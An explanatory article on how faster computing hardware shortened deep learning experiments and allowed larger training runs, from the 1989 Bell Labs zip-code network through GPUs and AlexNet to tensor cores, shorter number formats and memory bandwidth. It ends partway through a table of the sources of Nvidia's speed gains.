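# How faster computing hardware has driven deep learning: quicker experiments and more compute in each one

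## What a deep learning experiment is and how hardware sets its length

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer adjusts a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until it fits a collection of examples. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognizers all use it. Deep learning depends heavily on computing hardware because researchers have few reliable ways to predict whether a change to a network will help, so they run an experiment in which they make the change, train the network and check the result. Since the 1990s, better hardware has cut the time a given experiment takes from weeks to minutes. The largest training runs still last months because researchers have used much of the added speed to run bigger experiments.

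### Networks, parameters and training runs

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and turns them into other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. It does this through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by the strengths of its connections, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, nearly all of which are these connection strengths, or weights. A small experimental network today has tens of millions of parameters, and some large ones have a trillion.

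In a training run, the computer repeats one short procedure many thousands of times. It feeds a batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It works backward through the layers to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a language model, the right answer is the next piece of text, so almost any document can be used for training. Practitioners measure the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

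A neural network trained on images learns its own detectors, without a programmer writing them. The first layers pick up edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine them into faces or objects (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). For a leading general-purpose model, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months.

### Why researchers work by trial and error

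Training sets the network's parameters, but people have to choose the other settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the size of each adjustment (the learning rate), the number of examples in a batch, and which data to use and in what proportions. Theory gives only loose guidance on these choices, and intuition is often wrong.

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that trains and publishes open models, reports that training a language model on arXiv's vast stock of scientific papers doesn't improve it and can make small models worse. Hugging Face attributes this unexpected result to the papers' narrow academic style. Researchers at Marin, an open project to build language models, tried reformatted arXiv papers in the last phase of training. Their public log, *Selected Experiment Reports*, records "No major improvement compared to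 control", and uses the same words for a parallel trial with text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on another open model, the developers write that there is little theory for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers, "so we have to run multiple experiments" to find the right settings. In Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*, five practitioners complain that getting networks to work well involves "an astonishing amount of toil and guesswork." They add that published papers tend to gloss over the process to present a cleaner story.

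According to Google's companion guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a computer can't try every combination of settings because there are too many. No search algorithm can yet cover them efficiently unless a person first narrows the range.

Most changes that researchers try in deep learning experiments don't help. In early 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, set an AI agent (a language model that writes and runs code on its own) to improve the training of a small network. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, or about one in 35. Together, those changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. The ratio comes from one small model and 630 lines of code, so it may not hold elsewhere in the field, but it gives an idea of how many runs a modest improvement can take.

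### One research cycle

A deep learning experiment is one or more training runs that researchers make to learn whether an idea works. Google's guide gives the example that a network with more layers might make fewer errors. The researcher starts with a question this narrow because changing several things at once would make their effects hard to separate. The researcher then makes the number of layers adjustable in the code and checks that the program still works. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their accounts suggest that ideas take little time compared with coding and debugging.

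Next the researcher starts the runs. A fair comparison needs several learning rates at every depth, because the best learning rate usually depends on the depth, and a deep network with a bad learning rate can perform worse than a shallow network with a good one. Testing three depths at five learning rates each takes 15 runs.

The researcher compares the best run at each depth on validation data, which are examples kept out of training, and looks for reasons to distrust the comparison. If the best learning rate lies at the edge of the range, the range was probably too narrow, and the researcher has to widen it and run again. A single lucky configuration can also look like an improvement. If the evidence still supports the deeper network after these checks, that network becomes the baseline for testing the next idea. Otherwise the researcher drops or revises the change, and the cycle starts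 over.

A project can involve far more than 15 runs. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix data sources for language models, used more than 7,000 small networks, each of which took 0.2 to 2.6 hours on one chip, plus 44 runs with larger networks. The whole project took about 51,000 chip-hours, or almost six years on a single chip, and roughly a third of that time went into preliminary work and failed jobs.

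The turnaround time of an experiment is the time from starting it to having its result. For an experiment that trains 15 networks, this is little longer than one training run if there are enough chips to train them all at once, but 15 times as long if one machine trains them in turn. Companies run many such experiments before they train the model they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes that final training run as only the last step in a long and expensive exploration.

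### Measuring a run and the speed of a chip

Nearly all the work in a training run is arithmetic on decimal numbers, mostly multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Researchers measure the amount of work in a run in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Compute can mean the amount of calculation in a run or the amount available to a company.

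A researcher can estimate the size of a run before starting it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method guide for a research organisation's database of AI models, gives this rule:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

For a language model, the examples are tokens. The factor of six is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, or four. If a network uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

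*Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes five Romanian language models, from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained on the same 131 billion tokens. Together they have about 11.4 billion parameters, so the rule gives 6 × 11.4 billion × 131 billion, or about 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP. This is close to the paper's total of 9.06 × 10^21.

Manufacturers state each chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, but real runs fall well short of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and software adds further delays. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for typical large runs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, which trained on H100 chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

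Utilization can be lower on newer hardware too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% of peak in steady running on Nvidia's B300, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The B300 in that project had a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 2.3 times the H100's, but at 21% of peak it is only about a fifth faster than an H100 at 40%. The models and software differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the chips, but it does show that peak speed alone is a poor guide to useful speed. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to have even lower utilization than final training runs, because failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs leave chips idle.

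### How long a run takes

Run time follows from these quantities by division:

run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization)

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use the same relation in reverse to estimate a published model's training compute from its training time and the chips it was trained on.

A run of 10^21 FLOP is a little smaller than the rule above gives for Rotaru's model with 1.5 billion parameters. If a researcher has eight chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, which is close to an H100, and reaches 40% utilization, the machine does 8 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^15 useful FLOP every second. Dividing 10^21 by that gives 312,500 seconds, or about 3.6 days. On 64 such chips, the run would take about 11 hours if splitting the work among them lost no time, but it always loses some. Utilization matters as much as the number of chips. At 20%, the eight-chip run takes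 more than a week.

Rotaru's training used 5,682 H100-hours, equal to four chips running for 59 days. Solving the formula for utilization with that figure gives about 45%, well within Epoch AI's range.

Suppose the researcher replaces the eight chips with eight that are ten times faster and run at the same utilization. The researcher can use them in two ways.

| Machine | Size of run | Run time |
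|---|---|---|
| Eight original chips | 10^21 FLOP | 3.6 days |
| Eight chips, ten times faster | 10^21 FLOP | 8.7 hours |
| Eight chips, ten times faster | 10^22 FLOP | 3.6 days |

With hardware that is ten times faster, a researcher can get the same result in a tenth of the time, or wait just as long for a run that uses ten times the compute. By Epoch AI's rule, the larger run could have ten times the parameters, ten times the data, or a bit over three times as much of each. The researcher can also split the gain between a shorter wait and a larger run.

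In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), every run lasts exactly five minutes on any machine, so a faster chip fits more training into each run but doesn't shorten it. Karpathy notes the drawback that results from different machines are not comparable, because the best network for five minutes on a fast chip may not be the best one on a slow chip.

### Four links between hardware and software

Better hardware is only one source of progress. Better algorithms matter too, and the two interact. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, set out four links between them:

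1. Faster hardware raises the performance that a given algorithm can reach, since researchers can train networks with more parameters on more data in a reasonable time.
2. Better software makes it possible to use more hardware at once. Brundage's example is DistBelief, a system for training networks on large computing clusters.
3. Either one can make a system do the same task equally well in less time: a more efficient algorithm on the same machine, or a faster machine with the same algorithm.
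4. Faster hardware speeds up the search for better algorithms, because researchers can run more experiments, and more varied ones, in a given time.

Hardware and software gains are hard to tell apart. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips in 168 hours, and he can now train a model with a better score on eight chips in about three hours. Newer chips and better training methods both contributed to this drop from 5,376 chip-hours to about 24.

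Brundage's last link concerns the pace of research, while the others concern the performance of individual systems. If this link is strong, faster chips both improve the models people train on them and help people discover better methods. Brundage argued for the link but did not measure it.

How much faster hardware helps depends on what holds researchers up. Suppose each cycle takes two days of coding and a run of 3.6 days. A tenfold faster machine shortens the cycle from 5.6 days to about 2.4, so the researcher gets a little over twice as many cycles, not ten times as many. The emphasis on coding and debugging in Owen's interviews suggests that such limits were real in 2024. Karpathy's agent, by contrast, gets through about 12 five-minute runs an hour, so the runs take up nearly all the time. The five researchers from leading AI companies in *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI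 progress* considered a more extreme case, in which AI systems do all the research work and think 30 times faster than people. Even then, compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often takes runs that use a lot of compute, and the AI systems would have to wait for them to finish.

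## Training runs from 1989 to 2012: from weeks on workstations to days on graphics cards

In the mid-1990s most machine learning researchers worked on Unix workstations from Sun or Silicon Graphics, which typically ran at about 10 million FLOP/s. An H100's peak speed is around 100 million times higher. According to LeCun's *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019), training even a simple network to read handwritten digits on such a workstation could take weeks. LeCun, who developed several of these networks at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, was writing from memory, but training times that his group published in the 1990s support his account.

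Slow hardware had held back earlier research. From the 1950s to the 1980s, researchers mostly used units with only two outputs, because multiplication was slow and two-valued inputs need only addition. Today's training procedure, which works backward through the layers, needs units whose output changes smoothly. LeCun argues that such units became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-adds per second, and that this is one reason the procedure didn't catch on until the late 1980s.

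### Why researchers lost interest in the 1990s

Interest in neural networks faded in the mid-1990s and stayed low for more than a decade. LeCun gives several reasons, including slow computers. Before the internet, large sets of labeled examples existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech recognition. Researchers also had to write their own software from scratch. LeCun and his colleague Léon Bottou began work on SN, a program for training networks, in 1987 and had to create their own version of the programming language Lisp to control it.

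Few outsiders could benefit from this work, because research institutions at the time were reluctant to release their code. SN became open source only in 2002, when hardly anyone was still interested in neural networks.

LeCun doesn't rank these causes, and ranking them would be hard. The hardware was good enough for some valuable work. By the late 1990s, a system built around one of the Bell Labs networks was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank checks in the United States, yet most researchers had moved on to other methods.

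### A three-day run in 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a small, early convolutional network to read digits from real envelopes. A convolutional network slides small detectors across an image, using the same weights at every position. Training took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, for 23 passes through 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The network misread 5% of the digits in a separate test set.

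The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per example needs an adjustment for this network. Because the detectors reuse their weights at many positions, it had only 9,760 parameters but about 64,660 connections. Each connection costs a multiplication and an addition even when it shares its weight with others, so the estimate has to count connections:

6 × 64,660 connections × 7,291 images × 23 passes ≈ 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP

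Counting parameters instead would give less than a sixth of this.

Epoch AI lists the same network at 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP, which is 23 times as high. Since training also took 23 passes, the entry probably counts the passes twice. Applying the same calculation to a follow-up network from the same group supports the lower figure. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained a network with 98,442 connections, making 30 passes over 9,840 digits. The calculation gives 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP for that run, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.8 × 10^11.

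The follow-up run also took about three days, on a newer Sun workstation, the SPARCstation 1. If the zip-code network had needed 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP, the older machine would have been almost nine times as fast as the newer one, which isn't plausible. With the lower estimate, the newer machine did 2.7 times as much arithmetic in about the same time. The group had also updated its software, so the increase may not be due entirely to the chip.

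Spread over three days, 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP comes to about 250,000 FLOP/s, a fortieth of the speed that LeCun gives for workstations. But he was describing machines of the mid-1990s, and programs never reach a machine's full speed. The estimate also leaves out the work of calculating the curvature of the loss, which the training method did in addition to calculating the slope.

In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt the zip-code network with modern software and trained it on a 2020 MacBook Air. The run took about 90 seconds, nearly 3,000 times faster than the original. He could only approximate the original network and its data. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size, and he had to guess a few details of the design. His network misread 4.1% of its test digits, which suggests it was close to the original.

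The 3,000-fold speedup is well short of what modern hardware can do. The laptop averaged only about 720 million FLOP/s, because a tiny network that receives one image at a time gives a modern chip little to compute at once. When Karpathy tried an A100, a data-center chip from Nvidia, training was slower than on the laptop. He estimated that feeding in all the images together on such a chip would speed up the run by another factor of roughly 100, to about a second.

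Karpathy also tried training methods that researchers had developed since 1989. These cut the number of errors by about 60% but needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23. On the 1989 workstation, the improved run would have taken almost 12 days, so a researcher who knew the better methods would have had to wait four times as long for each result.

### Why other digit networks took weeks

By the mid-1990s the Bell Labs group had 60,000 training digits, about eight times as many as in 1989. This collection, called MNIST, became a standard test for machine learning. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, used it to compare several methods and gave the training time of each on a Sparc 10 workstation. Three of the methods were single convolutional networks of increasing size:

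| Network | Multiply-adds per image | Parameters | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet 1 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 1.7% |
| LeNet 4 | 260,000 | 17,000 | 14 days | 1.1% |
| LeNet 5 | 340,000 | 60,000 | 20 days | 0.9% |

A combination of three LeNet 4 networks got the error down to 0.7%, the best result in the comparison, but took 35 days to train.

The zip-code network took only days to train because both the network and its training set were small. LeNet 5 had about five times as many connections and was trained on eight times as many images, so each pass through the data took around 43 times as much arithmetic. The Sparc 10 was faster than the Sun-4/260, but not by enough to offset the extra arithmetic.

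These times also fit LeCun's figure of 10 million FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that training the version of LeNet-5 published in 1998 took 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP. A machine that sustained LeCun's figure would finish this in a little over three days. If the earlier version needed about the same amount of computation, a 20-day run means the workstation averaged 1.6 million FLOP/s, or 16% of its nominal speed.

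The time needed to train a given network fell quickly. By 1998, LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on a single processor of a Silicon Graphics server. Faster hardware may not explain the whole drop from 20 days, because the earlier training included distorted copies of the digits and the later procedure may have been different.

LeCun and colleagues wrote that five years earlier, a network as complex as LeNet 5 would have needed several months of training and "was therefore not even considered." They added that it would also have needed more data than they had, so a faster computer alone would not have been enough.

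Their comparison points to another likely reason researchers lost interest in neural networks, one that LeCun's later account leaves out. A rival method, now called the support vector machine, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. It matched LeNet 4's error of 1.1% after 10 days of training instead of 14, without any built-in knowledge about images. It took about two seconds to classify a digit, against 0.03 for LeNet 4, but a researcher who cared mainly about accuracy had little reason to prefer a neural network.

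### Why special chips didn't last

Bell Labs also tried to get around slow computers by building chips for neural networks. Its researchers worked on these for about a decade and produced, among others, Net32k and ANNA (Analog Neural-Network Accelerator). ANNA stored each weight as an electric charge and used analog circuits to add up the products of weights and inputs. It could run a trained network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond. According to LeCun, this was about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time, with comparable accuracy on zip-code digits.

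That speed helped little with experiments, because training was the slow part. ANNA held its weights with six-bit accuracy, which allows 64 different values, and the outputs of its units with only three bits, which allows eight. Many of Net32k's weights could take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Training changes each weight by very small amounts, and a change smaller than the gap between neighboring values would disappear. Even in 2019, LeCun recommended 32-bit arithmetic for research, so that researchers could rule out poor numerical accuracy when an experiment failed.

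The chips didn't succeed in commercial products either. Both were nearly used in machines that read envelopes and bank checks, but the developers eventually chose to run software on digital signal processors, programmable chips that many other products also used. LeCun concludes that unusual manufacturing methods and designs are hard to bring to market, and that the speed of the whole system matters more than the speed of one part.

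Le Cun and colleagues ran the trained 1989 follow-up network on an ordinary signal processor, where it classified more than 30 digits a second once the images were ready. The complete system, with a camera, processed only 10 to 12 digits a second, mainly because it had to resize each digit first. If the steps ran one after another, even an infinitely fast neural network chip would have increased the complete system's speed to only about 15 to 20 digits a second.

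ANNA's figures show a similar gap between peak and useful speed. Its theoretical peak was 4 billion connections a second, but it ran 130,000 connections in a millisecond, which is 130 million a second, or about 3% of the peak.

General-purpose hardware was also catching up. Within two years of ANNA, field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure) could run convolutional networks as fast as ANNA. The Sparc 10 in the MNIST comparison needed 15 milliseconds to run LeNet 1. At that rate, a network of 130,000 connections would take about 20 milliseconds, so ANNA's lead over a workstation had apparently shrunk from 500-fold to about 20-fold. The comparison is rough because the networks and software differed, but a lead shrinking that fast was a poor reason to design a product around a special chip.

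### From several weeks to about a day

Graphics cards, which eventually made training much faster, were developed for computer games. Each card contains a graphics processing unit, or GPU, whose many small cores do the same calculation on different parts of an image at once. Training a neural network also consists largely of doing the same calculations on different numbers.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) wanted to train deep belief networks with about 100 million parameters. These networks learn patterns from unlabeled data one layer at a time. The recent examples Raina and colleagues found in other papers had only 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, which they attributed partly to training times that could run to weeks on an ordinary processor.

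Raina and colleagues used an Nvidia GTX 280, a desktop graphics card with 240 cores and one gigabyte of memory. The main difficulty was getting data to the card. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the operation took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that was arithmetic. The rest was spent moving numbers between the computer's main memory and the card. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card throughout the run and sent over the training images in large blocks. They also split the calculations into small tasks, thousands of which could run at the same time.

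To measure the speedup, they timed single layers of different sizes on a million examples, first on the card and then on the two-core processor of the same computer:

| Weights in the layer | Two-core processor | Graphics card | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8.3 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
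| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

Raina and colleagues wanted to use tens of millions of examples for a layer as large as the previous one. Training on ten million would take about two weeks on the processor and five hours on the card. They reported that the card cut training for a complete four-layer network with about 100 million parameters from several weeks to around a day.

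### Was the baseline fair?

A speedup depends as much on the slow machine as on the fast one. In some ways, Raina and colleagues made a fair comparison between the processor and the graphics card. They used both of the processor's cores, tried two highly optimized matrix libraries, and reported times for the faster one. They also included the time the card took to move data.

Still, the largest speedups in their table are due in large part to the processor's poor performance on big layers. A layer with 45 million weights, about 11 times as many as one with 4.2 million, took the card 9.4 times as long, roughly in line with its size, but took the processor 42 times as long. Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speedup to the card's greater efficiency with large matrices, but this explains only a small part of the increase. If the processor had handled as many weights per second on the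 larger layer as on the smaller one, the card would have been about 19 times faster instead of 73.

The gain was smaller still, only about tenfold, for layers in which each unit is connected to just one patch of the image. These layers involve many small matrices instead of a few large ones. The large four-layer network used this kind of connection, yet its training time fell from several weeks to a day, a speedup of 20 times or more. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain unless the upper layers sped up much more than the patch layers that the team timed.

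Other comparisons from the period were less careful. *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported that a slightly newer card, the GTX 285, trained convolutional networks 95 to 115 times faster than a processor. For one of the largest networks, each image took 34 milliseconds on the card and 3.75 seconds on the processor, a 110-fold gap. But the processor program used only one of the chip's four cores. Dividing the work perfectly across all four would have cut that gap to about 28-fold, and better-optimized code might have cut it further.

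The speedup from graphics cards over efficient code on an ordinary processor was thus probably closer to 10 or 20 times than to 100, at least for many networks. That still changed what researchers could do, since a tenfold speedup cuts a three-week run to about two days.

### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained the network now called AlexNet to recognize objects in photographs. It was a convolutional network, like the LeNets, but had 60 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as LeNet 5. They trained it on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards with three gigabytes of memory each.

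AlexNet won that year's ImageNet competition by a wide margin. According to LeCun, it cut the error rate from 25% to 16%, where an error means the right category isn't among the network's five best guesses.

The Toronto team wrote that the main limits on the size of their network were the memory on their graphics cards and how long they were willing to spend training. Their experiments suggested that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets. Google trained a network that year on a cluster of 16,000 processor cores, but Epoch AI estimates that this run used 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, only about 30% more than the 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP that AlexNet used on two graphics cards.

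Graphics cards only partly explain this success. LeCun gives equal credit to better training methods, larger datasets and open-source software, and points out that groups at Microsoft, Stanford and the Swiss laboratory IDSIA had run convolutional networks on graphics cards before Krizhevsky did. Convolutional networks had set records in tasks such as detecting pedestrians, but computer vision researchers had largely ignored these results. AlexNet's results were much harder to ignore, and the team released its code so that others could build on it. Within two years, almost everyone in the field was using convolutional networks.

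The estimates for these runs show how researchers used the faster hardware:

| Run | Machine | Estimated compute | Training time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code network, 1989 | Sun-4/260 | 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP | 3 days | 250,000 FLOP/s |
| Follow-up network, 1989 | SPARCstation 1 | 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP | 3 days | 670,000 FLOP/s |
| LeNet 5, mid-1990s | Sparc 10 | About 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP | 20 days | 1.6 million FLOP/s |
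| AlexNet, 2012 | Two GTX 580 cards | 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP | 5–6 days | 1 trillion FLOP/s |

The average computing speed during training rose about four million times between the zip-code network and AlexNet. Part of the increase came from better software and from using two graphics cards instead of one machine. The Toronto team used the extra speed for a training run with about seven million times as much arithmetic, which would have taken about 59,000 years at the speed of the 1989 run. Their run still took nearly twice as long as the Bell Labs group's.

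## Why chips became faster and cheaper for neural networks

AlexNet appeared around the time general-purpose processors stopped getting much faster. Jeffrey Dean of Google writes in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) that their performance doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and every two years from 2003 to 2010. By 2017, experts expected it to double only every 20 years.

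At the earliest of these rates, a training run that took three weeks in 1990 would take about five hours on a computer from 2000. At the most recent rate, a run that took three weeks in 2017 would still take 15 days on a computer from 2027.

### Why ordinary processors slowed down

Until the mid-2000s, each generation of smaller transistors ran at a lower voltage, so engineers could make chips faster without making them much hotter. Then the voltage began to fall more slowly. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer run a single stream of instructions much faster without overheating the chip.

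Ordinary processors also use most of their energy on things other than arithmetic. They predict which instruction will come next, start work on it early and rearrange the order of operations, which helps with unpredictable programs such as web browsers. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the example of an ARM processor that uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction. Adding two 16-bit whole numbers takes only 0.032 picojoules, so more than 99.9% of the energy is overhead.

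Neural networks need little of this machinery. Dean points out that most of them consist of a handful of operations on large arrays of numbers, and that they work well with imprecise arithmetic. A chip designer can therefore leave out much of what makes an ordinary processor flexible and use the space for multipliers.

### Many simple units at once

Graphics chips were the first widely available hardware of this kind. In 2006 Nvidia replaced the separate circuits for different graphics tasks with many identical cores (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Groups of these cores share each instruction, so the chip fetches and decodes it once for the whole group.

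Raina and colleagues used graphics cards in 2009. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimates that moving deep learning to graphics cards made it 5 to 15 times faster at first, and more than 35 times faster by 2012.

Power and chip size limit how many units can be added. Dally notes that parallelism makes a chip faster but no more efficient, because doubling the units roughly doubles the power used. Chips also can't keep growing, because manufacturing equipment can print only a certain area in one piece. Nvidia's largest chips came close to that limit, and with its Blackwell generation in 2024 the company began building each processor from more than one piece of silicon. Most of the later gains therefore had to come from making each operation use less power and chip area.

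### Units that multiply whole matrices

A layer of a neural network computes many weighted sums, and for a batch of examples this amounts to multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called tensor cores to its chips to multiply matrices directly. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third in one step. The result has 16 entries, and each takes four multiply-adds, so one step performs 64 multiply-adds.

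The main benefit of matrix instructions is lower overhead. In Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs uses about 30 picojoules on a graphics chip. The arithmetic for a single 16-bit multiply-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead is 95% of the total. A matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, so overhead falls to 21%. If that instruction covers the 64 multiply-adds of an early tensor core, the total energy for each one falls from 31.5 to about 2.2 picojoules, a 14-fold reduction.

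Matrix units also reduce the amount of data a chip has to move, because they use each number several times. When a unit multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices, it uses each number in four products. With 128-by-128 matrices, the size that Google's TPUv2 chip handles, it uses each number in 128.

Google had started designing its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units or TPUs, after a rough calculation about speech recognition. Dean recalls that Google's new speech recognition network was much more accurate, but running it on ordinary processors for all the expected users would have required doubling the number of computers in Google's data centers. The first TPU had 65,536 small multiply-add units and ran trained networks 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and graphics chips of its day. It couldn't train networks, a capability Google added in the second version.

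Bell Labs had failed to find a lasting use for its neural network chips in the 1990s. Google had a better chance because it would use its chips itself, but the project was still risky. According to Dean, a chip takes 18 to 24 months to design, manufacture and install, and has to stay in use for at least three years to pay for itself. The designers therefore had to guess what researchers would want two to five years ahead. Matrix multiplication was a fairly safe guess, since almost every kind of network relied on it.

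### Shorter numbers

Computers store a decimal number in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, a fraction that holds the digits and an exponent that sets the size. A longer fraction makes the number more precise, and a longer exponent allows a wider range of sizes.

Short fractions save a lot of circuitry. A multiplier works like long multiplication on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other. The fraction has one extra digit that the computer doesn't need to store, so a format with M stored fraction bits needs about (M + 1) × (M + 1) small adding circuits. Dean gives the resulting counts for three formats, including bfloat16, which Google designed for neural networks:

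| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Range at full precision | Adders per multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 23 | 0.0000001 | About 10^-38 to 10^38 | 576 |
| Standard 16-bit | 5 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00006 to 65,504 | 121 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 0.008 | About 10^-38 to 10^38 | 64 |

A bfloat16 multiplier needs a ninth as many adders as a 32-bit one and about half as many as a standard 16-bit one, even though the two 16-bit formats take up the same space in memory. In Dally's figures, the measured area of a 32-bit multiplier is 4.7 times that of a standard 16-bit one, almost exactly the ratio of their adder counts (576 to 121). Shorter numbers also take less time and energy to move.

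Storing numbers in fewer bits makes them less precise. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a result of 1.003 rounds to 1. This rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%, which would be unacceptable in many scientific calculations.

Dean observes that range matters more than precision in deep learning, but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that each unit adds up many products, so rounding errors partly cancel. The direction of each adjustment in training is also only an estimate, because each batch is a small sample of the data, and later batches can correct small errors. Numbers outside the range cause more trouble. The slopes that guide training can be tiny, and the standard 16-bit format rounds a slope of 10^-8 to zero, so the parameter doesn't change. Bfloat16 stores it with only a small error.

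Rounding can still erase updates, as it would have on Bell Labs' ANNA chip. For example, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect in bfloat16. Training programs usually avoid this by multiplying in 16 bits while keeping the sums and a master copy of the weights in 32 bits. The first tensor cores supported this approach. They took in 16-bit matrices and could add up the products in 32 bits.

Nvidia's later Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that gains from shortening numbers can continue much longer, because there are few bits left to remove.

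### Getting data to the multipliers

Arithmetic now takes so little energy that moving numbers often takes more. According to Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a chip's main memory takes 640 picojoules, 173 times as much as multiplying two such numbers. Reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic units takes 5 picojoules.

Main memory is also slow. In 2016 Nvidia's data-center chips began to use high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the processor. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on these chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move to and from memory, doubled only about every 3.3 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows roughly 130-fold in a decade, while bandwidth grows about eightfold.

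The specifications in Dally's keynote and in his 2022 talk, *Deep Learning Hardware*, show the gap widening. The speeds are peaks for 16-bit arithmetic, except that the 2012 chip worked in 32 bits:

| Nvidia chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (billion bytes/s) | FLOP per byte | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X, 2012 | 3.95 | 250 | 16 | 300 W |
| P100, 2016 | 21.3 | 732 | 29 | 300 W |
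| V100, 2017 | 125 | 900 | 139 | 300 W |
| A100, 2020 | 312 | 2,000 | 156 | 400 W |
| H100, 2022 | 1,000 | 3,400 | 294 | 700 W |

Peak speed rose almost sixfold in the year between the P100 and the V100, with the same power and only 23% more memory bandwidth. Tensor cores account for most of that increase.

The fifth column gives the number of operations a chip must do per byte it moves to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP. If the chip reads each matrix once and writes the result once in 16-bit numbers, it moves 6n² bytes, so it does n/3 FLOP per byte. An H100 therefore needs matrices of at least about 880 by 880 to approach its peak speed. The K20X, using 32-bit numbers, needed matrices of only about 95 by 95.

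Researchers who work with small networks therefore gain less from new chips than the peak speeds suggest. A large batch helps, because it makes one of the matrices bigger. In an extreme case, Karpathy's copy of the 1989 zip-code network trained more slowly on an A100 than on a laptop.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

Dally estimates that Nvidia's chips became about 1,000 times faster at running trained networks in ten years, and divides the gain among four causes:

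| Cause | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 times |
| Instructions that do more work, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5 times |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 times |
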